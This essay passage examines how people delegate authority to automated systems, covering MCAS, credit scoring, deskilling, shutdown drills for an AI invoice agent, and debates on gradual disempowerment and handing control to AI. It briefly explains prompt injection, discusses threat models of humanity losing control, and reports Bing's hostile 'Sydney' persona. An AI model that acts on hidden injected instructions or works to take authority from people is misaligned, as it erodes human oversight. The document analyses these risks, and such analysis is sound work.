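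In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, and it left the system out of the pilots' manual.

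In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta activated MCAS more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer. The aircraft soon crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had dealt with the same fault on the same aircraft by switching off the motor that moved the tail, and had landed safely. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew, who by then knew of the procedure, also switched off the motor. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand, and 157 people died.

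Both crews had formal authority over the aircraft throughout, but the Lion Air crew lacked the information to use it and the Ethiopian crew lacked the physical means. Pilots' general loss of manual skill is a separate problem, and even with better skills the Lion Air captain would not have known that MCAS existed.

MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, lost authority only after crashes killed 346 people and regulators grounded the entire fleet. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once per event, and can't push harder than a pilot can pull. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

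### Credit scores

Bank loan officers once interviewed applicants and decided who could borrow, often with a good deal of prejudice. In 1958 the American company Fair Isaac began selling scorecards, which gave applicants points for facts such as how long they had held a job. A clerk could add up the points, and the lender set the score needed for a loan.

Lenders could justify this with their own records, which showed how earlier borrowers with each score had repaid. But the records could not show whether the people they refused would have repaid. Researchers who study bail judges have the same problem, because they cannot observe what defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released.

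Credit scores spread from individual lenders to the whole market. Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose score in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, launched automated underwriting systems that could recommend approval within minutes. A loan officer could still examine applications the software referred to her, but she had little reason to question those it had approved, because approval made the mortgage easier to sell.

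American law limited how lenders could use credit scores, but not how much they relied on them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. Since then, a lender that refuses an application has also had to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the regulations, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

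A lender can find the reasons for a refusal by working out which facts lowered the applicant's score most. Suppose she needs 620 points and has 560. Compared with a typical successful applicant, she lost 45 points for missed payments, 30 for a short credit history and 5 for a recent change of address. The lender's letter should name the missed payments and the short history. She can then correct an error or try to improve her record, but the law gives her no right to have a person reconsider the decision.

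The ban on discrimination in lending may have encouraged automation. A lender could defend a statistical formula in court more easily than a loan officer's impression of someone's character, and the regulations explicitly recognised scoring systems with sound statistical support.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's highest court was asked who really makes a credit decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of his score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and erase data about him. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

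If that were right, the law's protection against fully automated decisions would have had a gap. The lender could have said that a person made the decision, and it couldn't have explained the formula anyway because it had never seen it. SCHUFA could have explained the formula but wouldn't have had to, because it had decided nothing.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed a loophole in Article 22, the EU's rule on automated decisions. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22.

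The court in effect based its ruling on real rather than formal authority. The bank had the right to decide, but a low score from SCHUFA nearly always led it to refuse the loan. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells AI recommendations that its customers almost always follow.

The ruling did not ban credit scores. Article 22 has exceptions, and the court sent the case back to Germany to determine whether national law provided a valid one. The court also did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as relying on it "strongly", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a bank that approves one low-scoring applicant in five. Scoring companies gained duties to the people they score but kept their influence over lending decisions.

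### What the histories have in common

| System | What people delegated | Evidence beforehand | What went wrong | Main limit added | Did its authority shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program trading | Selling by formula | Models of ordinary markets | Crash of 1987 | Collars and circuit breakers | For a time; the collars ended in 2007 |
| Trading algorithms | Timing, size and route of orders | Faster, cheaper trading | Flash Crash and Knight Capital | Price bands and pre-trade limits | No, but it has firmer bounds |
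| TCAS | Choosing who climbs and who descends | Tests of a narrow task | Überlingen | A duty to follow TCAS | No, it grew |
| MCAS | Pushing the nose down | A review that assumed quick pilots | Two crashes | Two sensors, one activation, training | Yes |
| Credit scores | Ranking applicants, and often refusing them | Past borrowers' repayments | Refusals without explanation | Reasons and, in the EU, a right to contest | No |

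Automated systems gained authority in all three industries, usually in steps that left a person with a role. Stock exchange specialists received orders by machine before machines executed them, and loan officers used scores before most applications were decided by score. Accidents seldom reversed this and mostly led people to limit the systems. The only system in the table that clearly lost authority for good was MCAS, a recent addition that the aircraft could fly without.

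The limits in the table are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can limit what they delegate. People don't need to understand an algorithm to stop it with a circuit breaker. The evidence that people will set limits in time is weaker, since most of those in the table came after the damage. The Trident's landing system was an exception. A regulator could keep it out of service until the designers had made their case for it, and an airline could not gain an advantage by skipping that step. The SEC's rule for brokers also existed before Knight's failure, but Knight largely certified its own compliance.

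In all three industries, authority moved from the people who handled individual cases to the organisations that designed the systems and set their limits, not to the machines themselves. It moved from floor specialists to trading firms, partly from pilots to aircraft makers, and from loan officers to scoring companies. Those organisations are fewer in number and further from the consequences of their decisions. The engineer who raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, for example, does not share the pilot's risk of dying in a crash.

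Finance, aviation and credit have strong regulators, so they are not a fair sample of everything people have automated. Mistakes are especially easy to find in aviation, because a crash is impossible to hide and investigators can usually trace its cause. Credit is closer to most office work, where mistakes are harder to notice. If a score wrongly refuses 1% of a million applicants, 10,000 people lose a loan, but each of them sees only their own refusal letter.

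### Applying these lessons to general-purpose AI

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, can tell a pilot to climb or descend, but it can't send an email or change its own instructions. Its designers could list the situations it would meet and test it in a large share of them. No one can make such a list for a general-purpose AI agent, so a company can't calculate the agent's failure rate from those of its parts, as the Trident's designers did for its automatic landing system. The company can still give the agent a narrow job. An invoice agent, for example, would be much easier to test if it could only match invoices and propose payments.

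The older systems also changed slowly. The New York Stock Exchange took 30 years to go from automatic routing to automatic trading, and credit scoring took 37 years to go from the first scorecards to automated mortgages. AI developers replace their models several times a year. The failures at Knight and Boeing both followed changes to a system whose earlier version people had already accepted. Knight updated its software, and Boeing gave MCAS more power during development. If accidents tend to follow changes, a technology that changes every few months will have more accidents, and people will have less time to learn from each change before the next.

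Circuit breakers work partly because share trading passes through a few exchanges, which all track the same index and can halt trading together. The exchanges also keep the trading records, which allowed them to cancel thousands of trades after the Flash Crash. The actions of AI agents don't pass through a common exchange. A bank could halt all automated payments from one company, but nobody could pause every AI agent that was sending emails, or cancel an email after someone had read it.

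Deception is also a bigger threat to AI agents than to trading algorithms. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, which misled other traders' algorithms, including on the day of the Flash Crash. He could deceive them only through prices and orders, but an attacker can deceive an AI agent by hiding instructions in any document it reads, a technique called prompt injection.

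The most directly applicable lesson from Überlingen is that when a person and a machine may give conflicting instructions, somebody has to decide beforehand which one prevails. The two crews had less than a minute and could not stop in mid-air, so they needed a rule specifying which instruction to follow. A payment can usually wait, so the manufacturer can require both the manager and the invoice agent to approve it, allowing either to block it.

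## Testing whether authority can be taken back

A manager can stop the invoice agent by blocking every payment, but the invoices still have to be paid. To take authority back, the manufacturer needs both the right to switch the system off and the ability to operate without it. It has had the right since it signed the contract, but it can lose the ability without anyone deciding to give it up.

Suppose a clerk takes 12 minutes to handle an invoice. The 10,000 monthly invoices then need 2,000 hours of work, or 14 clerks at 150 hours each. The company had 14 clerks before it bought the AI agent and now has two, who can handle 1,500 invoices, or 15%, in their 300 hours. If the manager switches the agent off, 8,500 invoices go unpaid each month. She will probably switch it back on, even if she no longer trusts it.

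The company loses more than staff.

| What it loses | How this happens with invoices |
|---|---|
| Skill | The remaining clerks forget how to match a part-delivery to an order |
| People | Twelve clerks find other jobs or retire |
| Slack | Purchasing negotiates discounts for payment within a day, which no clerk can meet |
| Written procedures | The rule for a haulier who bills twice for each trip exists only in the AI agent's instructions |
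| Freedom to leave | The supplier's contract has a two-year minimum and keeps the records in its own format |
| Independent systems | The cash forecast takes its figures from the AI agent every hour |

Some of these are much easier to repair than others. A company can pay to end a contract in a day, but hiring and training a dozen people takes months. Missing procedures are hard to repair because the company may not know they are missing. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports experts' warnings that companies often document tasks such as bookkeeping badly and overlook work outside formal job descriptions. The manufacturer may therefore find out what its clerks did only after they have left.

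### What a fallback costs

Keeping all 14 clerks would cancel the saving from automation, so the company has to decide how many hours of manual work to hold in reserve. Let *w* be the cost of an hour of a clerk's time, *q* the share of months in which the company has to do without the AI agent, and *v* the amount it saves by paying a particular invoice on time. A clerk handles five invoices an hour. If she would otherwise sit idle, an hour in reserve costs *w* every month and saves 5*v* only in the months without the agent. It is worth paying for when

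> 5*qv* > *w*

At $40 an hour, with one such month in every 24, *v* has to exceed $192. Paying for stationery late costs far less than that, but an unpaid steel supplier can stop a production line. The company should therefore decide beforehand which bills the reserve will cover.

Idle clerks are also the most expensive kind of reserve. Suppose the two clerks normally check samples and phone suppliers about changed bank details, and this work is worth $35 an hour. A reserve hour costs the company only $5 in each of the 23 normal months. In the other month, the company pays the full $40 and saves 5*v*. The hour is worthwhile if 5*v* exceeds $155, so the threshold for *v* falls from $192 to $31.

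A standby contract with another AI supplier could cover all 10,000 invoices and might cost less than a single clerk. It would protect the company if one supplier failed, but not if both models accepted the same forged invoice. Some fallbacks aren't worth having at any likely price; telephone companies, for example, don't keep switchboard operators in case their exchanges fail.

### Bainbridge's ironies

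The formula assumes that the clerks can still do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why they might not. She was writing about industrial plants whose designers considered human operators unreliable. The designers automated whatever they could and left people the rest, which usually meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

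Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Some plants made operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is even harder. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at running the plant by hand. She also has to act when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. And she lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

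Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" skills that former manual operators had and later generations could not be expected to have. The manufacturer's two clerks learned the job before the AI agent arrived, but their successors may never have matched an invoice by hand. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

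Unlike an aircraft in flight, an invoice department can stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. The manufacturer can shut down invoice processing for a day or two at little cost, since most bills can wait that long.

### How disuse leads to more delegation

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes how the loss of skill can reinforce itself. People who delegate a task practise it less. If this makes them slower or worse at it, delegating more looks attractive, and they practise even less. Heydari credits Huang and Vishnoi with a formal model in which, under particular assumptions, this process produces lasting dependence.

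Suppose the manufacturer still gives unusual invoices to a clerk because the AI agent's mistakes would cost an average of $10 per invoice. The clerk takes 12 minutes at $40 an hour, which costs $8. After a few months with few unusual invoices, she is out of practice and takes 16 minutes, which costs $10.67. The company now saves money by giving these invoices to the agent too. Each decision is sensible when the company makes it, but the last one leaves the clerk with no practice at all.

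Heydari distinguishes losing the skill to review an AI system's work from checking less because the system has become more reliable and review is less valuable. People who check less for this reason still know how. More responsibility or a better incentive may restore their effort, but won't restore a lost skill, which takes practice or retraining.

A company can also misread the decline as good news. In Heydari's example, people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85, while their performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The AI's benefit appears to grow from 10 points to 15, although performance has fallen in both cases. A manager would make this mistake by citing how badly the clerks coped without the invoice agent to justify using it.

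### Skill loss that researchers have measured

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after they introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

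A change of habit seems a more likely explanation for this than disuse alone. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, and nearly half of the later examinations the researchers counted were still unassisted, so the doctors had plenty of practice working without it. Romańczyk suspected overreliance, according to Rogelberg (2025), and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was helping them.

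The decline may also have had nothing to do with AI. Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign doctors to work with or without it, and the two groups of patients differed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou points out that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect what the doctors found. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible causes. It found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in Budzyń's study.

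A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
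|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' performance had returned to its starting level. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss. More importantly for the manufacturer, the doctors in both countries kept inspecting bowels themselves when the AI was on, whereas the clerks stopped handling invoices.

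Airline pilots are more like the clerks, because an autopilot does the flying for them. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skill at controlling the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

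In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann reported less reassuring results about manual flying skills, from a study of 126 pilots who flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two groups differ in other ways, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Casner's result is probably the better guide for office work, because a clerk may forget which delivery notes to distrust even though she still remembers how to type a payment.

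### Systems that people have switched off

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure six days earlier. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

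The department needed to give one order to one company. Passengers also had alternatives, much as airlines had other aircraft when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Waymo's cars still ran on ordinary streets, and the company had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). People who wanted to take the freeway could hire a human driver, which would be harder if driverless cars had put most drivers out of work.

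Taking the authority away was easier than deciding when to return it. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo had paused freeway trips in May after several cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. The department said the November incident happened despite the earlier corrective action. This time Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return.

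Governments have also scrapped their own systems. In August 2020, after the pandemic had closed exam halls, England used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed for school-leavers. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of those grades. Ministers abandoned it four days after the results came out and used the teachers' grades instead, which was possible because every school had already submitted them. The reversal was harder for universities, which had begun filling places based on the algorithm's results.

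Australia took much longer to stop Robodebt, which estimated people's fortnightly income from annual tax records and demanded repayment of welfare benefits. Complaints were widespread by early 2017, but the government kept relying on these estimates until November 2019. In 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. The scheme could technically have been stopped earlier, but the ministers and officials with the authority to stop it did not want to and kept defending it.

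Companies that take authority back from AI often need people they no longer employ. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started recruiting human customer-service staff again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too much on a chatbot. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over three years because it was disappointed with its automated quality systems. Ford took back authority slowly and only in part, since it still uses AI for quality control.

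Former employees may not come back on the old terms. SHL, a company that sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 workers in the United States and Britain, and 16% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. That share looks too high for the whole workforce, but the conditions they named are more informative: 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8% would not return. A manufacturer that plans to call back its 12 former clerks in an emergency will probably have to negotiate terms with them first.

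### When the supplier has to go

A company may have to manage without an AI system it would rather keep. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

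That interruption lasted about 12 working days. If the invoice agent had depended only on Fable 5, the two clerks would have had to process the 6,000 invoices that arrived in that time, and they could have handled only 900. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer that had already tested its software with one of them could have switched quickly, perhaps with some loss of quality.

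The Pentagon had far more warning when it chose to drop Anthropic. It declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift certain restrictions on military use of its model Claude. The Pentagon planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August, but this took longer because Claude was built into several systems, including a data platform run by the software company Palantir, according to a BBC report relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). In mid-September, officials were still preparing to move classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, more than a month late.

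The Pentagon had the authority, the money and several rival suppliers, and it was replacing one AI system with another rather than with people. The manufacturer has less authority, less money and fewer suppliers to choose from, but its setup is simpler. It could keep it simple by having the cash forecast and other systems read invoices from the company's own database, so that they don't depend on which model or clerk entered the figures.

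### A shutdown drill

The manufacturer can find out whether it could manage without the invoice agent by switching it off on purpose.

1. Name one person who can order a stop at any hour, and a deputy for when she is away. Neither should need permission from a manager whose targets depend on the AI agent.
2. Write down which bills must still go out and how soon. For example, the clerks might have to make their first payment within two hours and handle 75 invoices a day, which is their share of 1,500 a month.
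3. Once a quarter, have the named person order the stop on an ordinary working day, without warning the clerks. The IT administrator then revokes the AI agent's logins and records when the last payment leaves. Asking the agent to stop would test only its obedience.
4. Have the clerks work from the written procedures, with some false invoices mixed in. Record the time until payments resume, the minutes per invoice, the errors, and anything they could learn only from the AI agent.
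5. Before restoring the logins, mark every bill the clerks have paid, so that the AI agent doesn't pay it again.

A one-day drill causes little disruption. About 500 invoices arrive, the clerks handle 75, and the agent clears the other 425 the next day. But a day is too short to expose problems that appear only when the accounts close, so one drill a year should last a week and include the end of a month.

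Suppose the clerks need 20 minutes per invoice instead of 12. Their 300 hours then cover 900 invoices, so the company's fallback is 9%, not 15%. Heydari suggests tracking how quickly performance recovers with practice. If the clerks need only 13 minutes by the third drill, they were only out of practice. If they still need 20, the work has probably changed or the procedures have gaps.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift to keep operators' skills from fading. Each clerk could similarly handle five random invoices a day before seeing the AI agent's answers. For two clerks, this would take 40 hours and cost $1,600 a month, and it would give the company an independent check on 200 of the agent's decisions each month.

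Drills are easier than real emergencies because everyone knows that the AI agent will be back, and nobody has to trace stolen money while paying the bills by hand. An announced drill also doesn't show whether the person named to order the agent's authority withdrawn would do so unprompted. Knight Capital's staff had no procedure for disconnecting their trading program, but even a manager who has one may wait for more evidence. The company can test how long she waits by showing her a realistic run of duplicate payments in a copy of the system and timing her decision. With a payment cap of $50,000 a day, waiting until the next morning could cost another $50,000.

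## Whether many small delegations add up to a loss of control

Because a shutdown drill tests only one company, it can't show what happens when thousands of companies, government departments and publishers each hand a little authority to AI systems for their own sensible reasons. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, without any AI system seizing power.

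Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems have also always needed people's work and consent, so one that treated people badly enough eventually failed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second protection may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In effect, they extend La Boétie's claim about tyrants to society as a whole, then ask what happens when machines can do the work.

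### Economies, states and cultures

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. A shopper can buy coffee in almost any town because people earn wages by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because she has wages to spend. If AI systems do the work, those wages stop, and companies have less reason to make what she wants. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

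People could lose influence over the economy without becoming poor. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%. They are twice as rich as before, but most of what the economy produces is no longer for them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land or energy. If land became five times as expensive in this example, people could afford only 40% as much as before.

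States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future automated state to today's oil states, which can raise money without taxing their citizens much and tend to be less responsive to them. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on workers' pay. If half the workers strike for a year, the lost taxes on their pay alone reduce its revenue by 30%. After automation, the government collects $150 billion, but only $15 billion comes from taxes on pay, so the same loss reduces its revenue by 5%.

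Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to survive. A destructive ideology could do only limited harm before the community that held it failed. AI systems can now write, select and spread ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it may have lasted partly because it was easy for machines to reproduce.

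When people lose influence over one system, they can lose influence over the others too. A company that profits from automation can lobby the government and advertise to the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. Using a system people still control to repair one they don't can also create a new weakness.

| Problem | Attempted repair | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their wages | The state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income | Citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes |
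| AI systems spread harmful ideas | The state regulates culture | The state gains influence over what voters believe |
| The state ignores its citizens | Citizens get more direct votes | Policy becomes more exposed to whatever AI systems persuade voters of |

### Whether people who aren't needed lose control

The historical premise is weaker than it first appears. Plantation owners needed enslaved people's labour, but that need gave enslaved people almost no rights. Being useful gives people power only if they can withhold what they contribute. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable influence in most democracies because they vote. Their case shows that people can keep their rights after they stop working, at least when they are a minority whose children and neighbours still work.

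The step from losing wages to losing control of the economy is also weak, because people who own the AI systems would still receive the profits. Rob Wiblin raised this objection in an August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper. Duvenaud replied that England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He added that kings who once owned everything became figureheads, and that idle owners of a machine economy they didn't understand might similarly find that nobody respected their property rights. But he called this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story, and said he had no decisive argument against people living off a small share for ever.

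The aristocrats missed out because other people built the new industries. Shareholders in AI companies already own part of the new industry, so the comparison fits them badly. It is a much better fit for people whose main asset is their labour, and ownership can protect them only if they acquire some.

Voters who own little might still keep control, but Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and fail to deliver it, because competition leaves them few options. He also expects unemployed citizens to have more time for protest, and governments to restrict their freedom in response. Wiblin saw a tension, since citizens with free time and AI assistance should be more powerful. Duvenaud answered that governments would impose the restrictions because of that power.

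Norway is some evidence against this pessimism. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and the oil money did not make its government unresponsive. However, Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to run the country, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nobody.

This also requires AI to replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters might interrupt that progress if their wages fell. Kulveit and colleagues reply that limits on AI would reduce wealth, and that the incentive to evade them would grow with the loss. Countries that kept such limits could also fall behind those that didn't.

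Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. His estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks the most likely path is partial disempowerment followed by a faster loss of control that completes it. The paper makes a good case that people would be more vulnerable if nobody needed their work, but it doesn't show that they would be powerless, because it leaves open what owners and voters could still do.

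### Losing the means to change course

A society can depend on machines without losing control of them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and also lose, for good, any realistic means of restoring it. People are still delegating authority, rather than giving it up, as long as they can revise the goals, the rules and how that authority is divided.

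By this test, a manufacturer that relies on an AI agent for all 10,000 of its monthly invoices is dependent but not disempowered, because it can change the agent's instructions or replace it at some cost. Suppose every bank and supplier began to require answers to payment queries within a second. The manufacturer could no longer go back to clerks on its own, but a law or an industry agreement could still slow the whole system down. Control would be lost only if laws and industry agreements could no longer do this either.

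Most of the measurements Kulveit and colleagues propose would detect dependence on AI. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. All of these could rise steeply while people kept the ability to reverse course. Evidence of disempowerment would have to come from attempts to change something. When a legislature, court or regulator orders a change in how an AI system works, researchers could record whether it happens, how long it takes and what it costs.

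The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using one company's model. If similar replacements took two years in 2030 and five in 2035, that would be a worrying trend, even if every replacement succeeded. Researchers could also test Duvenaud's forecast about politicians by listing election promises to keep people in charge of particular decisions, then checking how many became law and how many of those laws changed practice. A high success rate would be evidence against his forecast.

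No such record could prove that a loss of control was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover control by a given date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Anyone who waits for that proof will therefore act too late, so decisions have to be based on trends instead.

Their test also does not address how influence is divided among people. If ten owners could redirect every AI system and the other eight billion people could change nothing, humanity would in one sense still have the means to revise its goals, but most people would have lost those means.

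### Reasons to expect people to stay involved

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more people to work at specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising them. If that happens, the economy will still need people. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) add that nothing inherent in AI forces it to replace workers. They propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties as they work, so that people can step in.

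Unger and Narayanan argue that programmers would have found coding agents threatening rather than useful if the agents had learned to produce only finished programs that no person could read. In most other professions, they argue, AI developers have few records of how people do the work, so developers build systems that deliver only a final result. But Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that their approach is a minority position and that most of the industry is aiming at automation. They describe a choice developers could make, but do not show that developers will make it.

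Supervision also protects humanity's control better than it protects most people's influence. If two clerks supervise an invoice agent that replaced 12 of their colleagues, the clerks may be able to stop every payment, but their former colleagues have lost whatever leverage the job gave them.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, dispute the idea of AI as a successor to human institutions. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they call it a category error to treat large models as early forms of self-motivated agents. They class AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. A language model connects its user with the people who wrote its training text, although the user sees only a machine. So they do not expect even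 artificial general intelligence to produce a bureaucracy without humans, and predict a messy collision between imperfect technology and imperfect institutions.

This is a good objection to stories in which an AI system wakes up and takes over. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't need AI systems to have motives. Markets have no motives, and people often struggle to change what markets do. The comparison also doesn't show whether an organisation could run without people, because every market and bureaucracy so far has been full of people. Farrell and Shalizi's description of language models as loosely approximating human reasoning looks dated after AI's breakthroughs in mathematics later that year.

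### Handing over authority on purpose

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that nobody chooses, but in the autumn of 2026 a public argument began over whether people should give up control deliberately. The essayist Scott Alexander set out the case for doing so in October, in *Against Against Handover*. According to the summary in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026), Alexander rejects "successionism", the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers even at humans' expense. He finds "handoverism" plausible, the view that people should keep putting their own interests first but may serve them best by putting aligned AI systems in control.

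Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as favouring the most complete of his five versions. In that version, people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish the AI's benevolence, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. Based on her impression from conversations, not a survey, she estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some form of the view she attributes to Alexander.

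Mills (2026) reported on opinion inside Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November). According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. Mills also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in favour of turning over safety-critical decisions to AI. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. A company spokesperson said that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine it.

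Amodei replied the same day. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes his post, in which he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern the technology. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing over governance but sees clear benefits in many other cases, such as letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently.

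It is hard to tell from this how many people at Anthropic favour a handover. The Axios report relies on unnamed sources, and rival companies gain from making Anthropic look extreme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the report's framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's essays that he supports a handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Lovely's objection applies even if the denial is sincere. He argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all.

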